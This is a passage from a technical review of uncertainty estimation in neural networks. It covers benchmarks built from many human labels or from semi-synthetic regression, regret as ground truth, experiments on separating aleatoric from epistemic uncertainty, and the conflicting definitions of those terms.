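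A predicted probability is easier to check when one input has many outcomes. If 35 of 50 people call a blurred image a cat, one can compare the network's predicted probability of "cat" with 70%. Gawlikowski and colleagues mention this kind of ground truth but ask how many people it requires and how to choose them. With 50 people, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points around 70%.

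CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and coauthors published in 2019, has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) uses the entropy of these labels as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and compares it with a network's estimates. Because the labels might be noisy, the experiments also include images cropped to as little as a quarter of their original width and height, which removes a known amount of information.

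*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that more than 80% of the images in CIFAR-10H have a unanimous label, so a test over the whole dataset gets its information about ambiguity from fewer than 2,000 images. At the other extreme, *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows a picture of a deer on which the annotators did not agree at all.

Unanimous labels can hide annotators' uncertainty. If each of 50 people is 60% sure that an image shows a cat and each may choose only one label, all 50 will choose "cat". *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) raises this objection and introduces CIFAR-10S, a dataset of 6,200 judgements on 1,000 images in which people gave probabilities instead of single choices. Networks trained on it performed about as well as those trained on CIFAR-10H, which used roughly 8.5 times as many annotators.

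The larger ImageNet ReaL-H has a different weakness. *Plex* (2022) explains that human annotators did not see an image if a set of models all agreed with its original label. The dataset treats these images as if every person had agreed on the label, so networks are judged partly against the confidence of earlier networks.

Annotators also disagree for more than one reason. An image may lack the detail needed to label it, or the annotators may not know how to tell two species of plankton apart. In the second case, an expert could identify the species from the same image, so the amount of disagreement depends on the annotators' knowledge as well as the ambiguity of the image.

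Despite these limits, researchers can use labels from many people to measure a network's *regret*, the part of its expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Suppose 60% of people label an image "cat" and 40% label it "dog", but a network predicts 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". Its expected logarithmic loss is 1.42 bits. A network that predicted 60% and 40% would still lose 0.97 bits, so the regret is 0.45 bits.

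Paplhám and colleagues treat regret as what an epistemic estimate should predict. They tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, the DCIC collection of real-world image datasets, and APPA-REAL, which contains many people's guesses of the age of each face. The table shows how well the ranking of methods by this standard agreed with their rankings on the usual tasks.

| Task compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
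|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs, similar to the training data | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs, very different from the training data | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Choosing examples to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The 0.21 for DCIC comes from a single set of unfamiliar images taken from the other datasets in the collection. On CIFAR-10H, repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave nearly the same ranking (0.93), so the low figures there are not just noise. Even the exact regret was a poor guide to which examples to label, since on DCIC choosing the images with the highest regret did about as well as choosing at random, or worse.

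Selective prediction agrees so well with regret on CIFAR-10H because a network's total expected loss and its regret put the images in almost the same order. The two orders differ more on one of the DCIC datasets, which contains photographs of trees. On that dataset, when networks were trained on the annotators' full distributions, the agreement between the rankings of methods by selective prediction and by regret fell to 0.25.

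### A regression benchmark with both true values

Another way to obtain ground truth is to create the uncertainty. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) randomly swaps some labels in image datasets, arguing that ordinary ones contain essentially no aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty with a known true value is harder to create. In the small "Noisy Sine" regression test in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the true noise is known at every point, but the epistemic estimate can only be compared with how sparse the training data are. *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (2021) partly solved this problem by using problems simple enough for a linear reference model to give the epistemic uncertainty exactly.

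Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Their benchmark is semi-synthetic, with real inputs and artificial answers:

1. They take the inputs from 13 real datasets in table form, such as chemical measurements of wine.
2. They draw a random function from a known prior and use it to compute the answers, then add noise of known variance. This variance is the true aleatoric uncertainty.
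3. They apply Bayes' theorem with the same prior to the training examples. The result is a *reference posterior*, which gives the plausibility of every function that could have produced the data.
4. They train a method on the examples and compare its estimates with the true values at new inputs.

The true epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$ is the expected extra squared error of the method's prediction $\hat a(x)$, averaged over the functions $F$ that are still plausible:

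$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[F(x)\big]}_{\text{limited data}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E[F(x)]-\hat a(x)\big)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

Suppose three functions are equally plausible and give 10, 12 and 14 at some input, while the network predicts 15. The variance of the three values is 2.67, and the squared distance between the prediction and their mean of 12 is 9. Adding these gives an epistemic uncertainty of 11.67. An ensemble whose members all predict 15 would give an estimate of zero. Measuring only the squared error relative to the true function would give 1 if that function gives 14, but nobody could tell from the data which function is true.

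Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The tasks combined three types of prior, four kinds of noise and two patterns of data coverage. The study measured how well each method ordered the inputs by uncertainty, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect order. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both, one of them a version of the distance-aware network SNGP. An evidential network was one of the two worst.

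Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance term more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty. The estimates therefore largely miss errors caused by the model's bias, as in the ensemble whose members all predict 15.

In the benchmark, spectral normalisation, which helps a network keep different inputs apart, improved four methods that rely on the features of a single network, raising their estimates' correlation with the full epistemic uncertainty by about 0.10. It made no difference to ensembles or dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

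Wizgall and colleagues also tested the same methods on out-of-distribution detection, training them on white wines and measuring how well they recognised red ones. Red wines are chemically so different that simple distance from the training data identifies them almost perfectly, and here the ranking of methods closely matched the main benchmark. When the researchers selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, so that only the combinations of measurements differed, the ranking no longer matched. Ensembles did best, with a top score of 0.67, while the two winners of the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55, close to guessing. Which method performs best can therefore depend on the unfamiliar inputs chosen for the test.

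This is the most direct test of both kinds of uncertainty so far, but it covers only regression on tabular data, and the neural networks that generate the answers are small. Methods rank somewhat better when the answers come from a prior like their own, although the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the estimates, so a method could report a tenth of the true uncertainty everywhere and still get a perfect score.

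### Explaining the cause

The fifth gap has changed least. Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that a person may find an uncertainty score reasonable for the wrong reason. If a network assigns high uncertainty to a cloudy satellite image, the person will probably attribute it to the cloud, but the cause may be an unusual roof colour. The uncertainty might then stay low for the next cloudy image. Not knowing the cause makes it hard to predict whether the scores will remain useful on another dataset.

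They mention work by Antorán and coauthors as an early attempt to explain uncertainty estimates, and suggest that building physical knowledge into networks could help. Four years later, He and colleagues still named explanation as a direction for future research. Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts would provide a coarse explanation, but only if a high epistemic estimate comes from missing knowledge and not from noise in the data, such as cloud cover.

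## Experiments on whether methods separate the two kinds

*Disentanglement* means producing separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, each of which responds only to its own cause. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is useful with two photographs that a network can't classify. A person may recognise an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, but if something hides the object, a person can't identify it either and someone has to take a new picture.

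A test of disentanglement changes one cause of uncertainty and watches both estimates:

| Change | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data, or unfamiliar inputs | Should rise | Should stay the same |
| More random errors in the labels | Should stay the same | Should rise |

Checking only that each estimate rises with its own kind of uncertainty does not show that a method separates the two kinds. A method could report its total uncertainty as both its data and its model uncertainty and still pass, because the total rises when either kind does.

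### Four methods on a noisy curve and on faces

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and an ensemble of five networks. DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout is a form of variational inference that adds random changes to the weights. The regression data followed the curve $x\sin x$ with noise that grows with $x$. They trained the networks on 1,000 points with $x$ between 0 and 10, then used them to make predictions for $x$ up to 15.

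Dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty even where training data were plentiful. For inputs beyond 10, the ensemble and Flipout predicted constant noise, although the standard deviation of the true noise grows by about half between 10 and 15. This second failure is more excusable because the training data do not determine the noise there.

Changing the loss gave clearer evidence that the two estimates interact. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori replaced the usual Gaussian loss with a version that gives more weight to examples with a large predicted variance. Other researchers had designed this version to improve the noise estimate, but outside the training range it also raised the epistemic estimate for the ensemble and lowered it for Flipout.

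For classification they used FER+, a set of face photographs in which ten annotators each assigned every face to one of eight emotions. Each network predicted a mean and a variance for every class score. As in regression, the average of the variances gives the aleatoric part and the variance of the means gives the epistemic part. To get an entropy for each part, one draws random scores around the overall mean with that part's variance, passes them through the softmax and averages the resulting probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still teaches this method.

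On the five test images with the most ambiguous labels, the aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the annotators' votes. The epistemic probabilities varied more between methods, and Flipout gave an epistemic uncertainty of zero for all five. Five images are too few for firm conclusions, but the separation method also has a flaw that doesn't depend on the data. If all members give two classes the same mean score, they agree completely and the epistemic variance is zero. But the softmax of two equal scores is 50/50, so the "epistemic" entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value.

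### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran the first large comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and distance-aware networks, and tested them on 13 tasks with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One method was too unstable to include on ImageNet. The others all started from the same type of pretrained network there and trained for 50 passes over the data. They repeated each method's best configuration with five random seeds.

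Twelve of the methods give a distribution over predictions, so the entropy decomposition applies to them. For each, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. A different decomposition also gave strongly correlated estimates.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable on ImageNet. The dataset has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a good epistemic estimate should be somewhat higher for ambiguous images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this correlation is at most 0.45, by comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic uncertainty under the second decomposition.

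They then asked which score works best for each task, whatever its label:

| Task | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Recognising corrupted images | Mahalanobis score best, the distance-aware network DDU worst |
| Matching disagreement among annotators | Nearly all methods between 0.37 and 0.46 (rank correlation) |
| Detecting the network's own errors | Most methods close to an ordinary network, two evidential methods clearly better |
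| Abstaining on uncertain images | Most methods nearly equal, the evidential methods no longer ahead |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling much better than an ordinary network |

The *Mahalanobis score* measures how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of the nearest class. Much of its success at recognising corrupted images came from training that included images with the same severity of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The task is also an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty, since corruptions such as blur remove information and should raise the aleatoric estimate too.

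The evidential methods led at detecting errors but lost that lead at abstaining, because they were less accurate. Suppose network A classifies nine of ten images correctly, and its one error has the fourth-highest uncertainty. Network B classifies only six correctly, but its four errors have the four highest uncertainties. B's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct answers perfectly, while three of A's correct answers are more uncertain than its error. But if each network declines its two most uncertain images, A gets seven of the remaining eight right and B gets six.

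Results on the small images of CIFAR-10 did not predict results on the larger images of ImageNet well. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between method rankings on the two datasets was below 0.5. On ImageNet, the scores detected errors almost as well on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones, even though accuracy fell below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 error detection got worse as accuracy fell.

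### Changing one cause at a time

In a study first posted in 2024, De Jong and colleagues changed the causes of uncertainty directly, because a correlation across images doesn't show what either estimate responds to. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset in one experiment, and randomly reassigned between 0% and 100% of the labels in the other. They used the same four methods as Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, but with ten networks per ensemble, on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain activity.

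Nobody can observe the true uncertainties $U_a$ and $U_e$, so the experiments use the network's error rate in their place. When data become scarce, the rise in errors stands for $U_e$, and when labels become noisy, it stands for $U_a$. With $u_a$ and $u_e$ for the two estimates and $\rho$ for their correlation with the error rate, the *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error* is

$$\mathrm{UDE}=\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

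A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports its total uncertainty twice would have a correlation of 1 in all four places if the total followed the error rate exactly, which gives a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Separate variances for the class scores | Entropy decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
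| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

By this measure, the approach with separate variances is no better than reporting the total twice, and the entropy decomposition is only moderately better. De Jong and colleagues name ensembles the best method overall, although Flipout has the lowest average error.

Most of the remaining error comes from the aleatoric estimate, which changes with the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it usually rose with more data, probably because the networks were overconfident when trained on small datasets. With 1% of the data, they made a hundred times as many passes over each example, enough to memorise it and predict its label with near certainty. The low entropy then reflects overfitting much more than the clarity of the images.

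The results also depend on how the networks were trained. The next table breaks down the error for three ensembles, all using the entropy decomposition. Zero is best in every row.

| Source of error | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate doesn't follow label noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic estimate doesn't follow scarcity of data | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
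| Aleatoric estimate follows scarcity of data | 0.947 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Epistemic estimate follows label noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Total (average) | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both checks, one of the few reported successes. At the other extreme, both of the pretrained ensemble's estimates responded to both causes. Its three members started from the same weights and barely disagreed.

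The evidence for the ImageNet success is limited to one run with four dataset sizes and four levels of label noise. The measure also ignores how large a change is. If the aleatoric estimate rose from 1.00 to 1.03 bits in equal steps as the error rate rose, the correlation would be 1, although the change would hardly matter. Each estimate is also an average over the whole test set, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the estimates are separate for individual images.

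### House numbers among photographs

*Position* (2026) reports an experiment that shows this gap between averages and individual images. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits a house number, so the epistemic estimate should be high for these photographs.

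The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The epistemic estimate was not systematically higher for the house numbers, and across all images it rose steadily with the aleatoric estimate. When the ensemble declined to classify its most uncertain images, the epistemic estimate was the worst measure for selecting them, and the aleatoric estimate did better.

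De Jong and colleagues found something similar when they left one class out of training and then tried to detect images from it. With ensembles on CIFAR-10, an image from the missing class had a higher aleatoric estimate than an image from a known class 69% of the time, and a higher epistemic estimate 70% of the time. They excluded this test from their error measure, partly because the two estimates performed so similarly on it. Including it would probably have made the methods look worse.

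Aldomà and colleagues also swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training set. Accuracy fell, the average aleatoric estimate rose and the average epistemic estimate stayed roughly constant, as the label-noise test requires. But images with a higher aleatoric estimate still tended to have a higher epistemic one, so an ensemble can pass the test on average while its two estimates remain closely linked from image to image. The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, and more accurate networks might separate the house numbers better. However, the link also appears in the much larger benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues.

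### The ceiling on disagreement

Aldomà and colleagues argue that an ensemble's size limits how much epistemic uncertainty it can express. For the mutual-information term, the limit follows from a short argument. Pick one of the $M$ members at random and call it $m$. Each member is equally likely, so the uncertainty about which one it is equals $\log M$. The mutual-information term is the amount by which seeing the label $Y$ reduces this uncertainty:

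$$I(Y;m)=H(m)-H(m\mid Y)\le H(m)=\log M$$

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, $H(m\mid Y)$, can't be negative. For five members the upper bound is $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits, or 1.61 nats. The ensemble reaches it only if no class gets probability from more than one member, for example if each member is certain of a different class. By comparison, the total entropy can reach 3.32 bits on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 9.97 bits on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

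Aldomà and colleagues suggest that, because of the ceiling, very different degrees of unfamiliarity may produce similar epistemic estimates. This is possible, but the ceiling is unlikely to explain most of the results. If three members are certain of "horse", one of "dog" and one of "ship", the estimate is 1.37 bits, well below the ceiling. Agreement among the members is a more serious problem for unfamiliar images, because it makes the estimate close to zero whatever the ceiling.

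### Why the two estimates rise together

One possible explanation is that the true uncertainties are themselves related. In regression they must be, because noisier data leave a learner less sure of the true value. The average of 100 measurements, for example, has a variance of 0.01 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.04 if it is 4. A correct epistemic variance should therefore rise with the noise. In classification, however, the mutual-information term for a coin tossed 100 times, with a uniform prior, is about 0.007 bits whether heads came up 50 times or 95 times. So it is reasonable, at least in simple cases, to expect this term to stay constant under label noise.

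De Jong and colleagues point out that in a dataset where ambiguous images are also rarer, good estimates of the two uncertainties have to be correlated, so correlation alone doesn't prove that a method fails to separate them. That is right, but they also describe a high correlation on ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model. In their own proof, each estimate is the true uncertainty plus some error, and independent errors would make the estimates less correlated than the true values. If the true correlation is at most 0.45, estimated correlations of 0.78 and above are too high. The 0.45 is uncertain, however, because noise in the annotators' labels could have lowered it.

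Another explanation is that both terms of the entropy decomposition come from the same softmax probabilities. A given change in the scores moves these probabilities a lot when the classes are nearly tied and only a little when one class is far ahead. In the table, two networks choose between two classes. In every row, the gap between the class scores differs by 2 from one network to the other, so the networks disagree equally about the scores.

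| Average gap between the class scores | Probability of the first class | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% and 27% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 95% and 73% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 99.8% and 98.2% | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Both parts fall together as the average prediction becomes more confident. This could explain why the correlation appears in so many different methods.

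However, the formula doesn't make the link inevitable. After 100 tosses, the estimate of a coin's score (the logarithm of its odds) has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for a fair coin and 0.46 for one that lands heads 95% of the time. An ideal learner would therefore be less sure of the scores where its predictions are more extreme, which would offset the effect in the table. Members that disagree equally about all scores approximate that learner poorly.

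Other evidence points to poor approximation. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) reports that existing methods each capture only some of the sources of variation between plausible predictions. De Jong and colleagues improved disentanglement on CIFAR-10 by raising the dropout rate to 0.5, with little loss of accuracy. Pretraining clearly made it worse in their experiments. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because according to de Jong and colleagues the CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues were trained from scratch, and their estimates were also highly correlated.

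Most plausibly, these causes act together. Ambiguous images are often rare, the softmax ties the two terms together, and the available approximations don't correct for it.

### Separate scores and separate calibration

If the shared formula is part of the problem, one remedy is to compute the two estimates in different ways. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis score with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The classifier's uncertainty reflected disagreement among annotators, while the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to it, as an epistemic estimate should be.

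This result is promising, but separate formulas help only if each score is good at its own task, and a score that measures something irrelevant can also have a low correlation with the other. The Mahalanobis score's training also included similar corruptions. DDU combines a density score with softmax entropy in much the same way, but without training on corrupted images. Its density score came last at recognising them, ranking a corrupted image above a clean one in only 67.5% of comparisons.

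*JUCAL* keeps the ensemble but adjusts the two kinds of uncertainty separately after training. Ordinary temperature scaling has one constant, so it makes all predictions more or less confident together. The new method has two. If $z_m$ is the list of class scores from member $m$ and $\bar z$ is the average over members, the adjusted scores are

$$z_m'=\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar z+c_2\,z_m}{c_1}$$

The constant $c_1$ makes every member more or less confident, and $c_2$ moves the members further apart or closer together. In the middle row of the table above, the score gaps are 3 and 1 and the average probability is 84%. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$, the gaps become 4 and 0, and the average probability falls to 74%. If both members had a gap of 2, the same adjustment would change nothing. The method uses the pair of constants that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on a calibration set.

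The main experiments used ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with 10% of it. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, the two constants reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. On most datasets, five models calibrated with the two constants did better than 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. A simpler method, which applies one temperature to every member before averaging, also improved the ranking of uncertain cases and reduced the size of prediction sets, so the gains are not all due to the second constant.

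The 50-model ensembles gave lower epistemic estimates with the full training set than with 10% of it on all six tasks, and the five-model ensembles did so on five. The aleatoric estimate did not consistently fall with more data, in contrast to the strong dependence on dataset size that de Jong and colleagues found. This is the pattern expected of disentangled estimates, but the comparison covers only two dataset sizes and doesn't test whether the epistemic estimate is unaffected by label noise.

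The calibration procedure doesn't guarantee separation either. Its loss depends only on the averaged prediction, so two pairs of constants that give the same average get the same loss, even if they divide the uncertainty differently. The improvement in predictions is well supported across the text datasets, but there is still little evidence that the two parts measure different things.

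## Whether two kinds are enough: the conflicting definitions

Experiments can't settle whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as long as researchers disagree about what the two terms mean. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) count nine schools of thought in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post on the ICLR conference blog. Four define epistemic uncertainty, two define aleatoric uncertainty, and the other three classify uncertainty by the modeller's intentions, by source or by task. Some of the definitions contradict each other even when applied to a single coin.

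### Two possible coins, or any possible coin

Suppose a learner has ruled out every probability of a coin landing heads except 0 and 1, and considers these two equally likely. The coin therefore has either two tails or two heads. Kirchhof and colleagues ask whether the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum or its minimum.

The two remaining hypotheses contradict each other completely, so the entropy decomposition gives zero aleatoric uncertainty and the maximum epistemic uncertainty, a mutual information of 1 bit. But if epistemic uncertainty depends on how many hypotheses are still plausible, it should be close to zero, because only two are left.

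A learner who considers every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally plausible seems to know much less, yet the mutual-information term is only 0.28 bits, the same as for the untossed coin. The table compares four beliefs, and its last column gives the term after the learner has seen one toss.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Mutual-information term | Term after one toss |
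|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual-information term measures how much better the learner could predict the next toss if someone revealed the chance of heads. Revealing it would remove all doubt in the top row but would hardly help in the third, where a chance of 0.3 or 0.7 still leaves the toss uncertain. Someone who cares about predictions can therefore defend the term's ranking, but someone who wants to know how much the learner has found out about the coin will object that the learner in the top row has ruled out almost every possible chance of heads and needs only one more toss to determine the right one.

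Kirchhof and colleagues also mention a third answer. Methods such as DDU define epistemic uncertainty by how densely the training data surround the input, so the answer depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen, not on the two remaining hypotheses.

### The axioms against mutual information

Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the view based on counting plausible hypotheses to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), who list properties that a good measure should have in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero when the learner is certain of one probability, and highest when the belief is uniform. It should not fall when the belief spreads out around the same mean, and it should not change when the belief shifts without changing its width.

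The mutual-information term fails the requirement about the uniform belief, as the table shows. It also changes when a belief shifts. For a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 the term is 0.039 bits, and for one between 0.6 and 1 it is 0.068. (Wimmer and colleagues compare the range 0.3–0.7 with 0.45–0.85 and report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the exact value for the latter is 0.043.)

However, the axioms do not put the top row of the table near zero. We can turn the uniform belief into one that lies entirely at 0 and 1 by replacing each chance of heads with 1 or 0 in the matching proportion, so that 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%. This spreads the belief out without changing its mean, so the spreading axiom requires the new belief to have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the uniform one. But the uniform belief is already supposed to have the maximum,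 so the two must tie. If the axiom is strict and requires an increase, the requirements contradict each other.

Wimmer and colleagues write only that a learner in the top row "undoubtedly knows more than nothing". That is a reasonable intuition, but their axioms don't express it. They also mistakenly state that mutual information, which is the total entropy minus the average entropy, violates the spreading axiom. Spreading a belief around the same mean leaves the total entropy unchanged and can't raise the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information can't fall.

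Wimmer and colleagues' argument against adding the two parts doesn't depend on these details. Before seeing any data, an ideal learner should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal epistemic uncertainty. If both have a maximum of 1 bit and the two parts must sum to the total, the aleatoric part is zero, even if the coin is fair. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true randomness. The usual aleatoric part isn't a bound, because for an untossed coin it is 0.72 bits, while the true value could be anything from 0 to 1.

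Wimmer and colleagues experimented with ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, when it should have risen towards its true value. De Jong and colleagues later saw it rise with more data on CIFAR-10, so even the direction of the error depends on the training. Wimmer and colleagues also shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels and found that the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low while accuracy collapsed. This is weaker evidence, because it depends on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty should rise as detail is lost. Someone who counts lost detail as aleatoric would expect the epistemic estimate to stay low.

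### Where the error of a wrong model belongs

The meaning of "irreducible" is just as unsettled. In the earlier example of a curved class boundary, the best possible prediction was wrong 10% of the time, the best straight line 20% and the learned line 24%. Every author agrees that the first 10 percentage points are aleatoric and the last 4 are epistemic. The middle 10 come from using a straight line where a curve is needed, and papers disagree on whether they are aleatoric or epistemic.

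| Aleatoric uncertainty means | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| The error of the best model in the chosen class | 20 points | 4 points |
| The error of the best possible prediction | 10 points | 14 points |

If "irreducible" means that more data would not help, the top row applies, because a straight-line model stays straight however many examples it is trained on. Kirchhof and colleagues find this definition in work by Schweighofer and coauthors, and point out that it also follows from the common requirement that epistemic uncertainty vanish with unlimited data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman instead count the same 10 points as epistemic, because someone can choose a better class of model.

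Many papers then define epistemic uncertainty as whatever remains after subtracting the aleatoric part, so changing one definition implicitly changes the other. This can also mislead an engineer trying to fix the problem, who may read that 20 of the 24 points are "aleatoric" and buy a better sensor, when replacing the line with a curve would remove 10 of those points at no cost.

### What disagreement between networks leaves out

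In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, a revision of their 2025 paper *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that this dispute persists for deep networks, even though such networks are flexible enough to represent almost any curve. A network that could represent the truth may still miss it systematically, because training on limited data requires *regularisation*, such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights, which smooths the learned function. They call the resulting error *estimation bias*.

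If all members of an ensemble smooth the curve in the same way, their predictions agree and their shared error inflates the predicted noise, just as the wrong mean inflated the estimated variance of the river's depth.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with data from the formula

$$y=\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=x^4$$

The curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise for $x$ near 0, and is smooth with large noise for $x$ near 1. A good method should therefore estimate mostly epistemic uncertainty near 0 and mostly aleatoric uncertainty near 1. Near 0, an ensemble of ten networks instead estimated considerable noise and little epistemic uncertainty where its predictions missed the oscillations.

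For comparison, they drew 20 separate training sets and trained 10 networks on each. The table gives averages for training sets of 100 examples, and its reference value is the variance across all 200 networks. The last column gives the square of the average bias, so that it is in the same units as the variance. The average of the squared biases would be at least as large as this figure.

| Method | Epistemic variance | Average bias | Bias squared |
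|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.022 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.016 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

The ensemble's squared bias was at least three times its reported epistemic variance. With 500 examples, both were smaller, but the squared bias (0.010) was still more than twice the variance (0.004).

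The ensemble's variance is also far below the reference. Jiménez and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance into a *procedural* part, from the randomness of training, and a *data* part, from the limited training sample. All members of an ordinary ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the procedural part. Training each member on a random resample of the data should help in theory, but in this experiment the variance was 0.006, no better than the ordinary ensemble's.

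They repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided the trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, and it was below the total on most trips, about 80% according to the text and about 70% according to a figure caption.

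The taxi data give less support to the claim about noise. On average, the ensemble's noise estimate was only 0.0004 above the reference value of about 0.122, although the gap was larger where the predictions were worse. That reference value also comes from networks of the same kind, trained on all the trips, so the comparison would miss any bias they share with the ensemble.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The separate check is sound advice, but not every method's estimates can safely be treated as lower bounds. The Laplace approximation in the table gave about a hundred times the reference variance, and an estimate that large can reflect a poor approximation more than missing knowledge.

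### When the two parts do not add up

Gruber and colleagues raise doubts about the sum itself with linear regression, a model far simpler than any neural network. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome for given inputs, $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)$, and everything else as epistemic. Even when the true relation is a straight line, the fitted line differs from it because the data are limited. A prediction interval for a new input $x_0$ accounts for both:

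$$x_0'\hat\beta\;\pm\;t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+x_0'(X'X)^{-1}x_0}$$

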